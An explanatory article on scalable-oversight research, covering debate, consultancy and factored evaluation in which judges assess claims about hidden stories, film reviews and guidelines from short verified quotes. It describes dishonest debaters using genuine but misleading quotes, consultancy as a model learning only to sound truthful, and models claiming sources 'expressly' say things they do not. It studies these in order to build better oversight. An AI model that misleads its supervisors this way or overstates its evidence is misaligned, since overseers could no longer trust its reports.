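# Judging Claims About Long Texts from Short Quotes

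## What does it mean to judge a long text from short quotes?

Judging a long text from short quotes means deciding whether a claim about the text is true without reading the text itself. The judge relies on passages chosen by people or AI systems that have read it, and on arguments about those passages. AI safety researchers use this procedure to study how people, or weaker AI systems, might supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

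In a typical case, someone must choose between answers to a question about a story they have never seen. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for language models that read long inputs, includes a question about why Syme, a character in a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, accepted a mission with another character, Tate. The right answer is that Syme expected to collect a reward along the way. A wrong answer is that he had no plan for his life and went for the adventure. The person choosing might get one line in which Syme talks about money, picked by someone defending the reward, and one line about his lack of prospects, picked by someone defending the adventure. Both lines could be genuine, even though the second is used to support the wrong answer.

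The source text is the document, and the judge is the person or model that evaluates claims about it. A quote is a passage copied word for word from the source text and shown to the judge as evidence. A verified quote is one that software has matched to the source text. A quote limit caps how much of the text a participant may show per turn or per step.

Hiding the story from the judge creates a gap in knowledge that experimenters can control. They know the right answer and can score the judge, who cannot find it alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described using a gap in knowledge to stand in for a gap in ability as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The substitute is imperfect because a judge who could have understood the story in an hour is better placed than a supervisor who could not follow the material at all. In *Debating with More Persuasive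 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that access to information is only one way in which future models may surpass their supervisors.

Quotes matter because everything else the judge reads is somebody's assertion. For debate to work, Irving and his co-authors require that the evidence a debater reveals "cannot be a lie". Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Khan and colleagues therefore told their judges to trust only verified quotes.

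### Debate, consultancy and factored evaluation

In a hidden-text debate, two debaters who know the source text argue for opposing answers before a judge who sees only the parts of the text they quote. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such debates between people, most of them from a university debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

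Debaters with unlimited rounds could end up quoting the entire story. Michael and colleagues therefore scored the judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally assigns to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, and so does one who becomes certain of the right answer after continuing twenty times. By then the quotes cover little more than a third of the story at most, so a judge who continued until the whole story had been quoted would score lower than one who guessed at the start.

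In consultancy, the procedure compared with debate, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's limits so that the judge would get as much text per round as in a debate, so the main difference is that the adviser has no opponent. They also intended consultancy to represent the worst case of a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound truthful. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues, who used language models as debaters, also found that judges were more accurate with debate.

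Factored evaluation splits an argument into steps and has people judge each step without seeing the others. The research organisation Ought tried it on film reviews. An expert who had read the review built a claim tree consisting of a main claim, subclaims supporting it, and quotes supporting each subclaim. Another expert added rebuttal quotes to undermine the claim or its supporting quotes. One participant then saw a single subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Another saw the main claim and the subclaims, and had to assume that the subclaims were true. The main claim passed only if every step passed. The method caught some false claims, though judges disagreed widely about individual steps.

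Someone who reads a whole debate can notice that a debater has quietly dropped a point or that two quotes seem inconsistent, which a person who sees only one step of a factored evaluation cannot. But that person's share of the work stays small however many steps there are, while a debate judge has to read every turn. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", the idea behind Ought's work, as a person dividing a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time, and compares this to the way a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to check. Both procedures break down a hard question, but debaters follow only the path they dispute most through the tree of possible arguments, while factored evaluation needs a judgment at every branch.

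### The 2018 proposal and the pixel experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their argument that a limited judge can be enough comes from complexity theory, and counting primes illustrates it. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a million. A judge who can only add, and test one number at a time, cannot check her total directly. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a false one. They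 keep splitting the half Bob picks until, after about twenty splits, one number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. More generally, a judge restricted to quick computations can check only answers that come with a short proof (the class NP), but with two perfect debaters the same judge can settle any problem solvable with a modest amount of memory (the class PSPACE).

If a count is false, at least one of its parts must be false too, so Bob can always find an error. But a false reading of a story might not be contradicted by any sentence short enough to quote. Irving and his co-authors called the complexity results only analogies, and said that experiments would be needed to find out whether debate works with people.

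Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge was an image classifier trained in advance to recognise a digit from six pixels picked at random from the pen stroke. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and a version given four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. Two programs then debated each image, which both could see in full. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They declared their digits at the start and took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke until the judge had six, or four for the second version. The program whose digit got the higher score from the classifier won. The honest program got credit for an image only if it won against each of the nine false digits.

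| Pixels shown | Classifier alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, digits declared first | Honest side wins, liar declares nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The gain usually cited, from 59.4% to 88.9%, compares two different tasks. Without debate, the judge had to choose among ten digits, but in the debate it only had to rank two. The last column is a closer comparison, because there the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Debate still improved accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and about 11 with four. Most of the remaining gain came from making the liar commit to one digit.

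The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and his co-authors attribute this to the rule that debaters could show only pixels from the stroke, so an honest debater facing a false claim of 8 could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Quotes have the same weakness, because a short passage can show that a text contains something but not that the rest of the text lacks it.

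The three also built a version for people, in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel. They played it informally and reported that lying was extremely difficult. The reveal mattered mostly as a threat, because a debater could use it to refute a false claim about a pixel's colour, and leaving such a claim unchallenged amounted to conceding it.

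### QuALITY

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset built for another purpose. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created it to test reading with questions that a model could not answer by searching for keywords. They hired 22 writers to read whole texts and write multiple-choice questions with four options each. The dataset has 6,737 questions about 381 texts, most of them science-fiction stories and the rest magazine articles and other nonfiction.

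Two groups of readers then tried each question. The timed group saw the question and options first, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to answer. The other group had no time limit. A question stayed in the dataset only if most of the untimed readers agreed on an answer and found the question clear. The hard subset is the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to new readers with no time limit, the majority answer was right for 93.5% of the questions overall and 89.1% of the hard ones. Picking the option that shares the most words with the text is right 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

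The answer to a "hard" question is hard to find in 45 seconds, but it may still be easy to show with a quote. Readers judged that a hard question required a third or more of the text in only about a quarter of their ratings, although they agreed poorly with one another. *L-Eval* likewise reports that extracted paragraphs are enough for most QuALITY questions. A debater who has read the story can therefore often point to one decisive passage. But that passage is usually a paragraph or more, and the 250-character limit allows only about 45 words, so the debater still has to cut. Michael and colleagues made their test harder by dropping questions that readers thought a sentence or two could settle.

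Using stories also means that judges start with little idea which answer is correct, as the experiment requires. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer between a 45% and 55% chance of being correct.

### Why limit the judge's view when models can read whole books?

A language model in 2026 can take in a 5,000-word story at once, so a model acting as judge lacks the story only because the experimenters withhold it. Human judges have a more practical reason to work from quotes, because reading takes time. QuALITY's untimed readers needed 50 to 60 minutes for one text and its twenty questions, while the sessions of Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words. Nobody can supervise thousands of answers a day at an hour per text. Some material is also too large for any person to examine in full. Irving and his co-authors had in mind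 a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet, and Ought hoped eventually to evaluate claims about entire collections of books.

Another reason is that models make mistakes when they read whole books, though the evidence on this is changing quickly. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark NoCha, which contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. One claim in each pair is true, and the other differs only in a false detail. One pair on NoCha's website concerns whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. She cannot, because the object is actually a cure for a poison. A model reads the whole novel, about 98,600 words on average, and gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing yields 25%. The best model of mid-2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right. People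 who had read the books labelled 97.4% of single claims correctly, which is a more lenient measure. Karpinska and colleagues examined 121 pairs and found that 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. Models averaged 41.6% on those pairs, compared with 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle.

By August 2025, models had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha, according to *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025). That part consists of classic novels, which models probably saw in training, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar books. In *PRELUDE*'s own task, a model decides whether an invented backstory for a character fits the novel. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 from memory and 60.7 when given forty retrieved passages. People scored 81.7, but answered only a subset of the questions. The gap between the best model and people is therefore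 weak evidence about how well a model checks claims against a book it can see.

The NoCha scores from 2026 cover small models. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClueWeaver*, reported 64.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4% for GPT-5 nano. Models that run on local hardware scored between 49.5% and 59.5%. These figures are for final answers, apparently scored claim by claim, so they are not comparable with the pair scores of 2024, and they don't show how well the strongest systems can do. Tests of larger models use other tasks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, asked twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, about 103 full-length novels. Most struggled, except Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a novel fitted into a model's input, models scored 10.9 points higher on average with the whole text than with a few retrieved passages. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*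 (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier tasks over inputs of 128,000 tokens or more (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), but the scores of all the models fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Newer models have come out since, so of these reasons for limiting the judge, errors in reading long texts are the most likely to stop applying.

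Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be finding the right passage. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), a study of memory systems for long fiction, Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly when it had the relevant chapter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one. With passages from an ordinary search tool, both answered only 17.6% correctly. A debater who has read the text does this search for the judge, and so also decides which passages the judge never sees.

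## What does it show that a quote is real?

Verifying a quote shows that its words appear in the source. The judge also needs to know whether the quote, read on its own, establishes the claim, and whether the source as a whole supports it. Software can check the words almost perfectly. Checking whether the quote establishes the claim takes a reader, who needs only the claim and the quote. A quote can pass both checks and still mislead because of the text around it, and the judge cannot detect this from the quote alone.

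### Matching the words

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, an account of experiments with QuALITY stories at the AI company Anthropic, describes a typical check. The debater, a language model, puts each quote between tags that mark it as proposed. A program then searches the story for the quoted text. If it finds the text, it replaces the tags with ones that mark the quote as verified, and otherwise it marks the quote as unverified. The judge, another model, has instructions to trust only verified quotes, but these instructions don't show how judges react to the tags in practice.

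One of the stories contains the words "Blote directed the machine as it swooped smoothly toward the flat roof". If a debater copies this but writes "towards" instead of "toward", the meaning stays the same, but the program finds no match and marks the quote unverified, just as it would an invented one.

A program can allow for some slips by normalising both texts before it compares them. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of medical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first look for an exact match. If they don't find one, they put the quote and the source in lower case, replace curly quotation marks and the various dashes with plain ones, reduce each run of spaces to a single space, and delete reference markers, bullets and table markup. Then they compare the texts again. A quote with the wrong kind of dash now passes, but "towards" still fails.

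They also accept a quote with an ellipsis in the middle if the pieces on either side occur in the source in the same order. This rule is riskier because a dishonest quoter could shorten "This drug is not recommended for children" to "This drug is ... recommended for children" and pass. Few quotes in the study needed the rule (7.3% for one model and about 2% or less for each of the other thirteen).

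One debate in the Anthropic experiments shows how badly the tags can mislead. The question was where a character called Dan took another, Blote, in a flying carrier, and the possible answers were a time machine factory and a prison. The debater for the factory gave three quotes, and the program marked all three verified. In one of them, Blote says "this must be the assembly area" because the machines have a "bar-type construction". The debater for the prison quoted a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and the carrier passes through a barred door, but the program marked that quote unverified.

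The right answer is the prison. Blote has apparently mistaken the bars for parts of a time machine. The update does not explain why the prison quote failed, but a copying error seems more likely than a made-up quote, because the quote fits the right answer so well. A judge who relied only on the tags would have chosen the factory.

The program also doesn't check what the debater writes around a quote. In another debate from the same experiments, about a passenger, Mrs. Perkins, and a crew member, Johnny, one debater introduced a line as Mrs. Perkins's question when it was Johnny's answer to her. The opposing debater used a single line about Johnny laughing as evidence that he was amused on two different occasions. These quotes carried the verified tag because the words appear in the story.

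### GopherCite

Developers can also prevent a model from misquoting. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that finds web pages through Google Search and answers a question with a quote from one of them. The researchers, who included Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, saw quoting as a component that debate could use.

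GopherCite writes its answer, the title of the page and the quote in a fixed format, with symbols marking the start and end of the quote. After the opening symbol, the software lets the model produce only text copied exactly from the page. Without this constraint, the model copied quotes exactly about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

Menick and colleagues started with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it a few examples of the format and had it generate tens of thousands of answers. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and the researchers trained Gopher on about 5,000 of them. Raters also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 33,242 rated pairs to train a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They used the reward model's scores to train GopherCite further and to choose the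 best of up to 64 candidate answers to each question.

Raters decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it, meaning that the quote was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Answers from the best versions of GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 questions that people had typed into Google, and on 67% of 121 requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

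For comparison, correct answers with passages chosen by people passed 83.5% of the time on the Google questions. Correct answers paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article passed only 3.5% of the time. So the raters did not approve an answer just because it was correct and came with a genuine quote.

But the reward model, like the raters, was given only the chosen quote and not the rest of the page, so GopherCite learned to find quotes that are convincing on their own. Menick and colleagues warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". When they asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On the set of trick questions that included this one, 59.3% of the answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2%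 were true and informative.

A strict rater could have rejected the Red Bull answer from the quote alone, since the quote contains a slogan, not an effect of the drink. Another answer is harder to reject this way. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of Guy Montag, a fireman whose job is to burn such houses. Only the page title, *Fahrenheit 451*, shows that Montag is a character in a novel.

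Menick and colleagues also blame the requirement to quote. Probably no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because somebody had published an article debunking the myth that they use 10%. The system's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), suggested that future models could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement. It also proposed having an opponent look for quotes against the claim, as in debate.

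### Claims that go further than their quotes

Many models in 2026 copy accurately without any constraint, and the weak point is now whether the quote supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models on 222 questions, which a language model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections, answered in two or three sentences, and attached a short quote to every claim. The researchers used string matching to check that the quotes appeared in the text, and another model then judged whether the matching quotes alone supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 examples by hand, and one agreed with this judge on 91% of them and the other on 89%.

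| Model | Quotes that match the source | Claims with a matching quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Claims fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
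| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched, but it fully supported only 37.1% of its claims (about 43% in two repeat runs). Opus 5 writes many long sentences, which need more evidence, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claims under 25 words with a matching quote, Opus 5 fully supported 59.3% and GPT-5.4 fully supported 81.0%.

Zhang and colleagues sort the shortfalls into four types. One is strength inflation, in which a claim is stronger than its source. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Clinicians may consider drug A for adults over 60 with persistent high blood pressure." A model writes, "Adults over 60 with persistent high blood pressure should take drug A," and quotes the guideline's sentence in full. The quote is exact, and the drug, age group and condition all match. But "may consider" leaves a clinician free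 to decide against the drug, whereas a clinician who did so under "should" would be departing from the guideline. A judge can see the difference by comparing the two sentences. Strength inflation also covers claims that drop a "might" or present a suggestion as a fact.

If the model instead wrote that clinicians may consider drug A for all adults with persistent high blood pressure, it would widen the group in the quote, which is scope inflation. A causal upgrade turns an association into a cause, as when the quote is "Drug A is associated with fewer strokes" and the claim is that drug A prevents strokes. An unsupported addition is something in the claim that is not in the quote at all, such as a dose of 5 mg a day.

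Additions made up about 87% of the 3,145 shortfalls across all fourteen models, compared with 9% for inflated strength and 4% for inflated scope. There were only twelve causal upgrades. When a claim both overstated its quote and added to it, the judge had to choose an overstatement label, so the labelling rule did not cause overstatements to be counted as additions.

Many of the additions matched the guidelines. In one answer, Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quote mentioned only the aspirin and the dose. Zhang and colleagues had a model look for the missing evidence in the sections that Opus 5 had read. It found matching text for 92% of the partly supported claims with additions, which raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. A judge who notices an addition can therefore reasonably ask for another quote. If a claim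 says "should" where its quote says "may", another quote helps only if the text makes the stronger recommendation elsewhere.

The instructions were partly responsible because they asked for a short quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supports every point of the claim, quotes became 27% longer on average. The share of fully supported claims rose for thirteen of the fourteen models, including Opus 5, where it rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Quote limits in debates create the same problem. Opus 5's quotes averaged 176 characters under the original instructions, so a debater who may quote 250 characters per turn can fit only one quote of that length.

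### Checking a citation against the cited page

Lawyers also have to distinguish between a source that exists and one that supports their point. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A database search can catch invented cases, much as string matching catches invented quotes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can catch a real citation that does not support the claim.

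Verma took citations from court opinions and legal briefs, assumed they were correct, and altered them. Some alterations replaced the case with another. The hardest ones changed only the page number, so the citation led to a different page of the right case. The model read the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and decided whether the page supported the point.

The fourteen model configurations, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. These models are no longer the newest, but text length had little to do with their failures, because they were given the cited page. Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the point by chance. Legal analysts who checked 23 citations from each collection agreed with Verma's labels 88% of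 the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so the models may have done slightly better than the figures suggest.

In one example, the paragraph quoted a court as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma substituted a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its decision with a sentence about context, but that sentence is not on the page.

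Verma found three recurring errors among the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted:

- GPT-5 invented support. In about two-thirds of these cases, it asserted that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that was not there.
- It treated a shared topic as support. Another page of the same case often concerns the same dispute or the same statute, and GPT-5 did not check whether the page established the particular point.
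- It did not look for the quoted words. When the paragraph contained a verbatim quote, that quote was missing from the cited page in 92% of the cases.

String matching would have flagged the quotes that were missing from the text, with very little computation. A model that judges support is therefore a poor replacement for string matching, and it makes sense to run both.

Verma then told the models to look for quoted words on the page, not to accept a shared topic as support, and not to call a statement express unless it was on the page. On court opinions, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages but also rejected more of the good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 77.9% of wrong pages, up from 59.2%, but rejected 36.4% of good citations, up from 11.9%. Verma concludes that the instructions made models more likely to reject citations in general, not better at picking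 out the wrong ones. That is less true of Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and rejected one point more of the good citations, although it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

Scientists misrepresent their sources too. A 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge estimated that 25.4% of citations in medical journals contained some error about what the source supports, and 11.9% contained a major one. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such errors into nine categories.

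| Category | How the citation departs from its source |
|---|---|
| Numeric error | Changes a number, such as 30% of participants to 50% |
| Opposite | Reverses the finding, so that a treatment that worked did not |
| Entity error | Changes a name or other detail, such as which AI model the researchers used |
| Tortured phrase | Garbles a standard term, such as "human-made consciousness" for artificial intelligence |
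| Over-generalisation | Extends a finding about Twitter to all social media |
| Over-specific | Presents a general finding as narrower than it is |
| Partial evidence | Adds something that the source passage neither supports nor refutes |
| No evidence | Cites a passage with nothing in it that supports the claim |
| Other | Fits none of the above |

Partial evidence corresponds closely to the unsupported additions in the medical study, and over-generalisation to inflated scope. Liu and colleagues have no category for inflated strength, but one of the real citations they collected is a good example. The source, a survey of 220 papers, found that researchers had held between 1 and 96 focus groups, with a median of 5. A later paper cited the survey as *recommending* three. Liu and colleagues file this under "over-specific", but the more serious problem is that the later paper turned a description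 of what researchers do into advice about what they should do. The researchers who conducted the survey later checked 205 articles that cited it and found this kind of error in 50.7% of them.

The dataset accompanying the categories contains 1,453 citations, each paired with a passage from the source. Of these, 504 are correct. Most of the errors are artificial, made by altering correct citations, so their frequencies do not measure how often each kind occurs in real papers.

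Liu and colleagues asked eight models to label each citation as correct or as one of the nine kinds of error. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses examples of a category or applies the label wrongly. The models' average scores across the categories were between 47 and 60 when they could reason at length before answering. When any error label was accepted for an incorrect citation, they scored between 92 and 97.

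The second result looks much better than Verma's, but the task was easier. About 45% of the incorrect citations were in the "no evidence" category, on which the models scored between 92 and 99. They scored only 28 to 53 on over-generalisation and 19 to 43 on partial evidence, where the passage supports something close to the claim. They also did worse than expected on garbled terms and wrong names, because they tended to correct the mistake in their reasoning before judging the citation.

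## Can judges who each see one step of an argument tell true claims from false ones?

Judges who each see one step can catch some false claims, but in the one experiment that tested this directly, they also rejected many true ones. William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought ran the experiment with film reviews and published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Under the settings that worked best, the judges accepted one of 25 false claims and rejected 14 of 24 true ones. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, and other settings did much worse.

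### An earlier attempt with music reviews

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an earlier, more ambitious design. A judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could lie about a quote's wording or its position in the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge chose between those answers by the same procedure. The process ended only when judges chose without asking more questions.

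The arguments grew too large to finish. In one, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then tried letting the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, as debaters do, and decided to start again with much smaller arguments. Skilled participants also sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought planned to give each task to several people and combine their answers.

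### Claims, quotes and judges

In the film-review experiment, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review in full, then wrote a main claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert's opinion determined whether a claim counted as true or false.

The same expert built the claim tree, even for a false claim. A second expert added rebuttal quotes, without any explanation of what they were meant to refute. Each tree came in three versions:

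- Depth 0 was the main claim alone.
- Depth 1 added quotes that supported the main claim directly, and rebuttal quotes.
- Depth 2 put subclaims between the main claim and the quotes, again with rebuttal quotes.

For the claim about gender relations, an expert might write one subclaim that the women in the film make the important decisions and another that the men who obstruct them look foolish. The depth-2 version would then have three steps, two from quotes to a subclaim and one from the subclaims to the main claim. Every judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a written explanation.

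At depth 1, a judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal quotes, or about 35 words of each. At depth 2, the judge of the main claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 characters of rebuttal quotes.

Ought built trees for 51 reviews, and 49 of them received at least four judgments on every step. Of these 49 main claims, 24 were true and 25 false. The participants made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps, an average of 4.2 per tree, and each step received an average of 7.5 judgments. Nobody judged both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. Because the pool of participants was small, some people judged several steps of one tree. The researchers asked them whether they had already seen relevant material and discarded their judgments if they had.

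### From judgments to a verdict

The researchers combined the judgments on a step by taking a chosen percentile of them, and the step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. Suppose four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the threshold is 20%. The 25th percentile, interpolated between the two lowest judgments, is 17.5%, so the step would fail. If the researchers used the 50th percentile instead, the result would be 25% and the step would pass. A low percentile therefore gives the most doubtful judges the most influence.

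A claim counts as true only if the judges accept every step of its argument. An argument for a false claim should contain at least one bad step, and a judge will examine that step alone. But each additional step is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are independent, they will accept all four steps of a sound argument with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They will therefore reject about a third of true claims despite sound arguments. To accept 90% of such claims, they would have to accept each sound step about 97.4% of the time.

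Larger trees make this much harder. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. If each claim in such a tree had three subclaims, the tree would have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and judges would have to accept each sound step about 99.7% of the time to keep 66% of the true claims. If the procedure followed a single branch, judges would see five steps, and accepting each sound step 90% of the time would keep 59% of the true claims.

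### The results at each depth

Participants who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall, the share of true claims that are accepted. They prioritized precision because they considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. For each depth, they searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

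| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, yet the search found a setting with perfect precision, because that setting accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. The settings for depths 1 and 2 came from the same kind of search, so their precision would probably be lower on new claims.

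With seven or eight judgments on a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. The average depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, and a single judgment well below 23% could be enough to reject the claim. Other settings at depth 2 gave quite different results. The counts in this table follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
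|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

In the middle row, a step passes if roughly three-quarters of its judges think it more likely true than false, which resembles a rule someone might choose in advance. This setting accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones (Ought's discussion counts nine false claims, but its figures imply eight). With so few claims, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers had set a threshold before the experiment, based on earlier work, but dropped it because the set-up had changed too much.

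The results are more encouraging when each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its judgments. Nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, while only one of the trees for true claims did. Judges therefore found a clearly implausible step in about a third of the arguments for false claims, but seldom in arguments for true ones.

The experiment does not show that splitting an argument into subclaims helps. Judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim at depth 2 than at depth 1. The comparison also favored depth 2, because judges of the main claim could see more text (although some of the extra characters were standard wording with no information) and the experts were told to write claims that suited depth-2 trees. A large benefit should have been visible under these conditions, but 49 trees are too few to rule out a modest one.

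The claims were not a representative sample either. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the claims and built the trees. They might have been worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, which would have made the false claims easier to catch. The claims also stayed close to what the reviews said, because a small tree cannot support a complicated inference. The researchers let the number of judgments vary between steps, and they changed the instructions to judges slightly during the experiment, though they did not think the change made much difference.

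### Disagreement among the judges

Judges often gave very different probabilities for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average judgment was above 50% on most steps, including many whose claims the experts considered false. Some true claims convinced nearly every judge, but no false claim was rejected as widely. This helps explain why the 1st percentile worked better than the middle of the range, since an average would hide the low probabilities given by the few judges who had noticed a problem.

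Taking a vote among more judges can correct some kinds of disagreement. *VERISCORE* (2024), a study of fact-checking for long answers written by models, examined nine items on which its human checkers had disagreed. Sometimes a checker had made a mistake, such as misreading a name, which a vote would usually correct. But checkers also interpreted wording differently, for example when a claim had "can" and the evidence had "could". Other claims were long and complicated, or the evidence supported them only through a further inference. A vote on such items may only show which interpretation is more common.

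*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for the supervision of AI research. Most schemes for splitting up a hard judgment assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about the parts too. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is unclear whether that was true of the film reviews, because the results at depths 1 and 2 were similar.

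### Why true claims failed

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Ought blamed eight of these rejections partly on mistakes by the expert who built the tree. Three trees did not give clear enough evidence, three contained a vague or badly defined claim, and three contained a subclaim that was too specific (one tree had two of these faults). In five cases, it was debatable whether the main claim was true. Indirect evidence, which is hard to fit into a small tree, contributed to six of the rejections.

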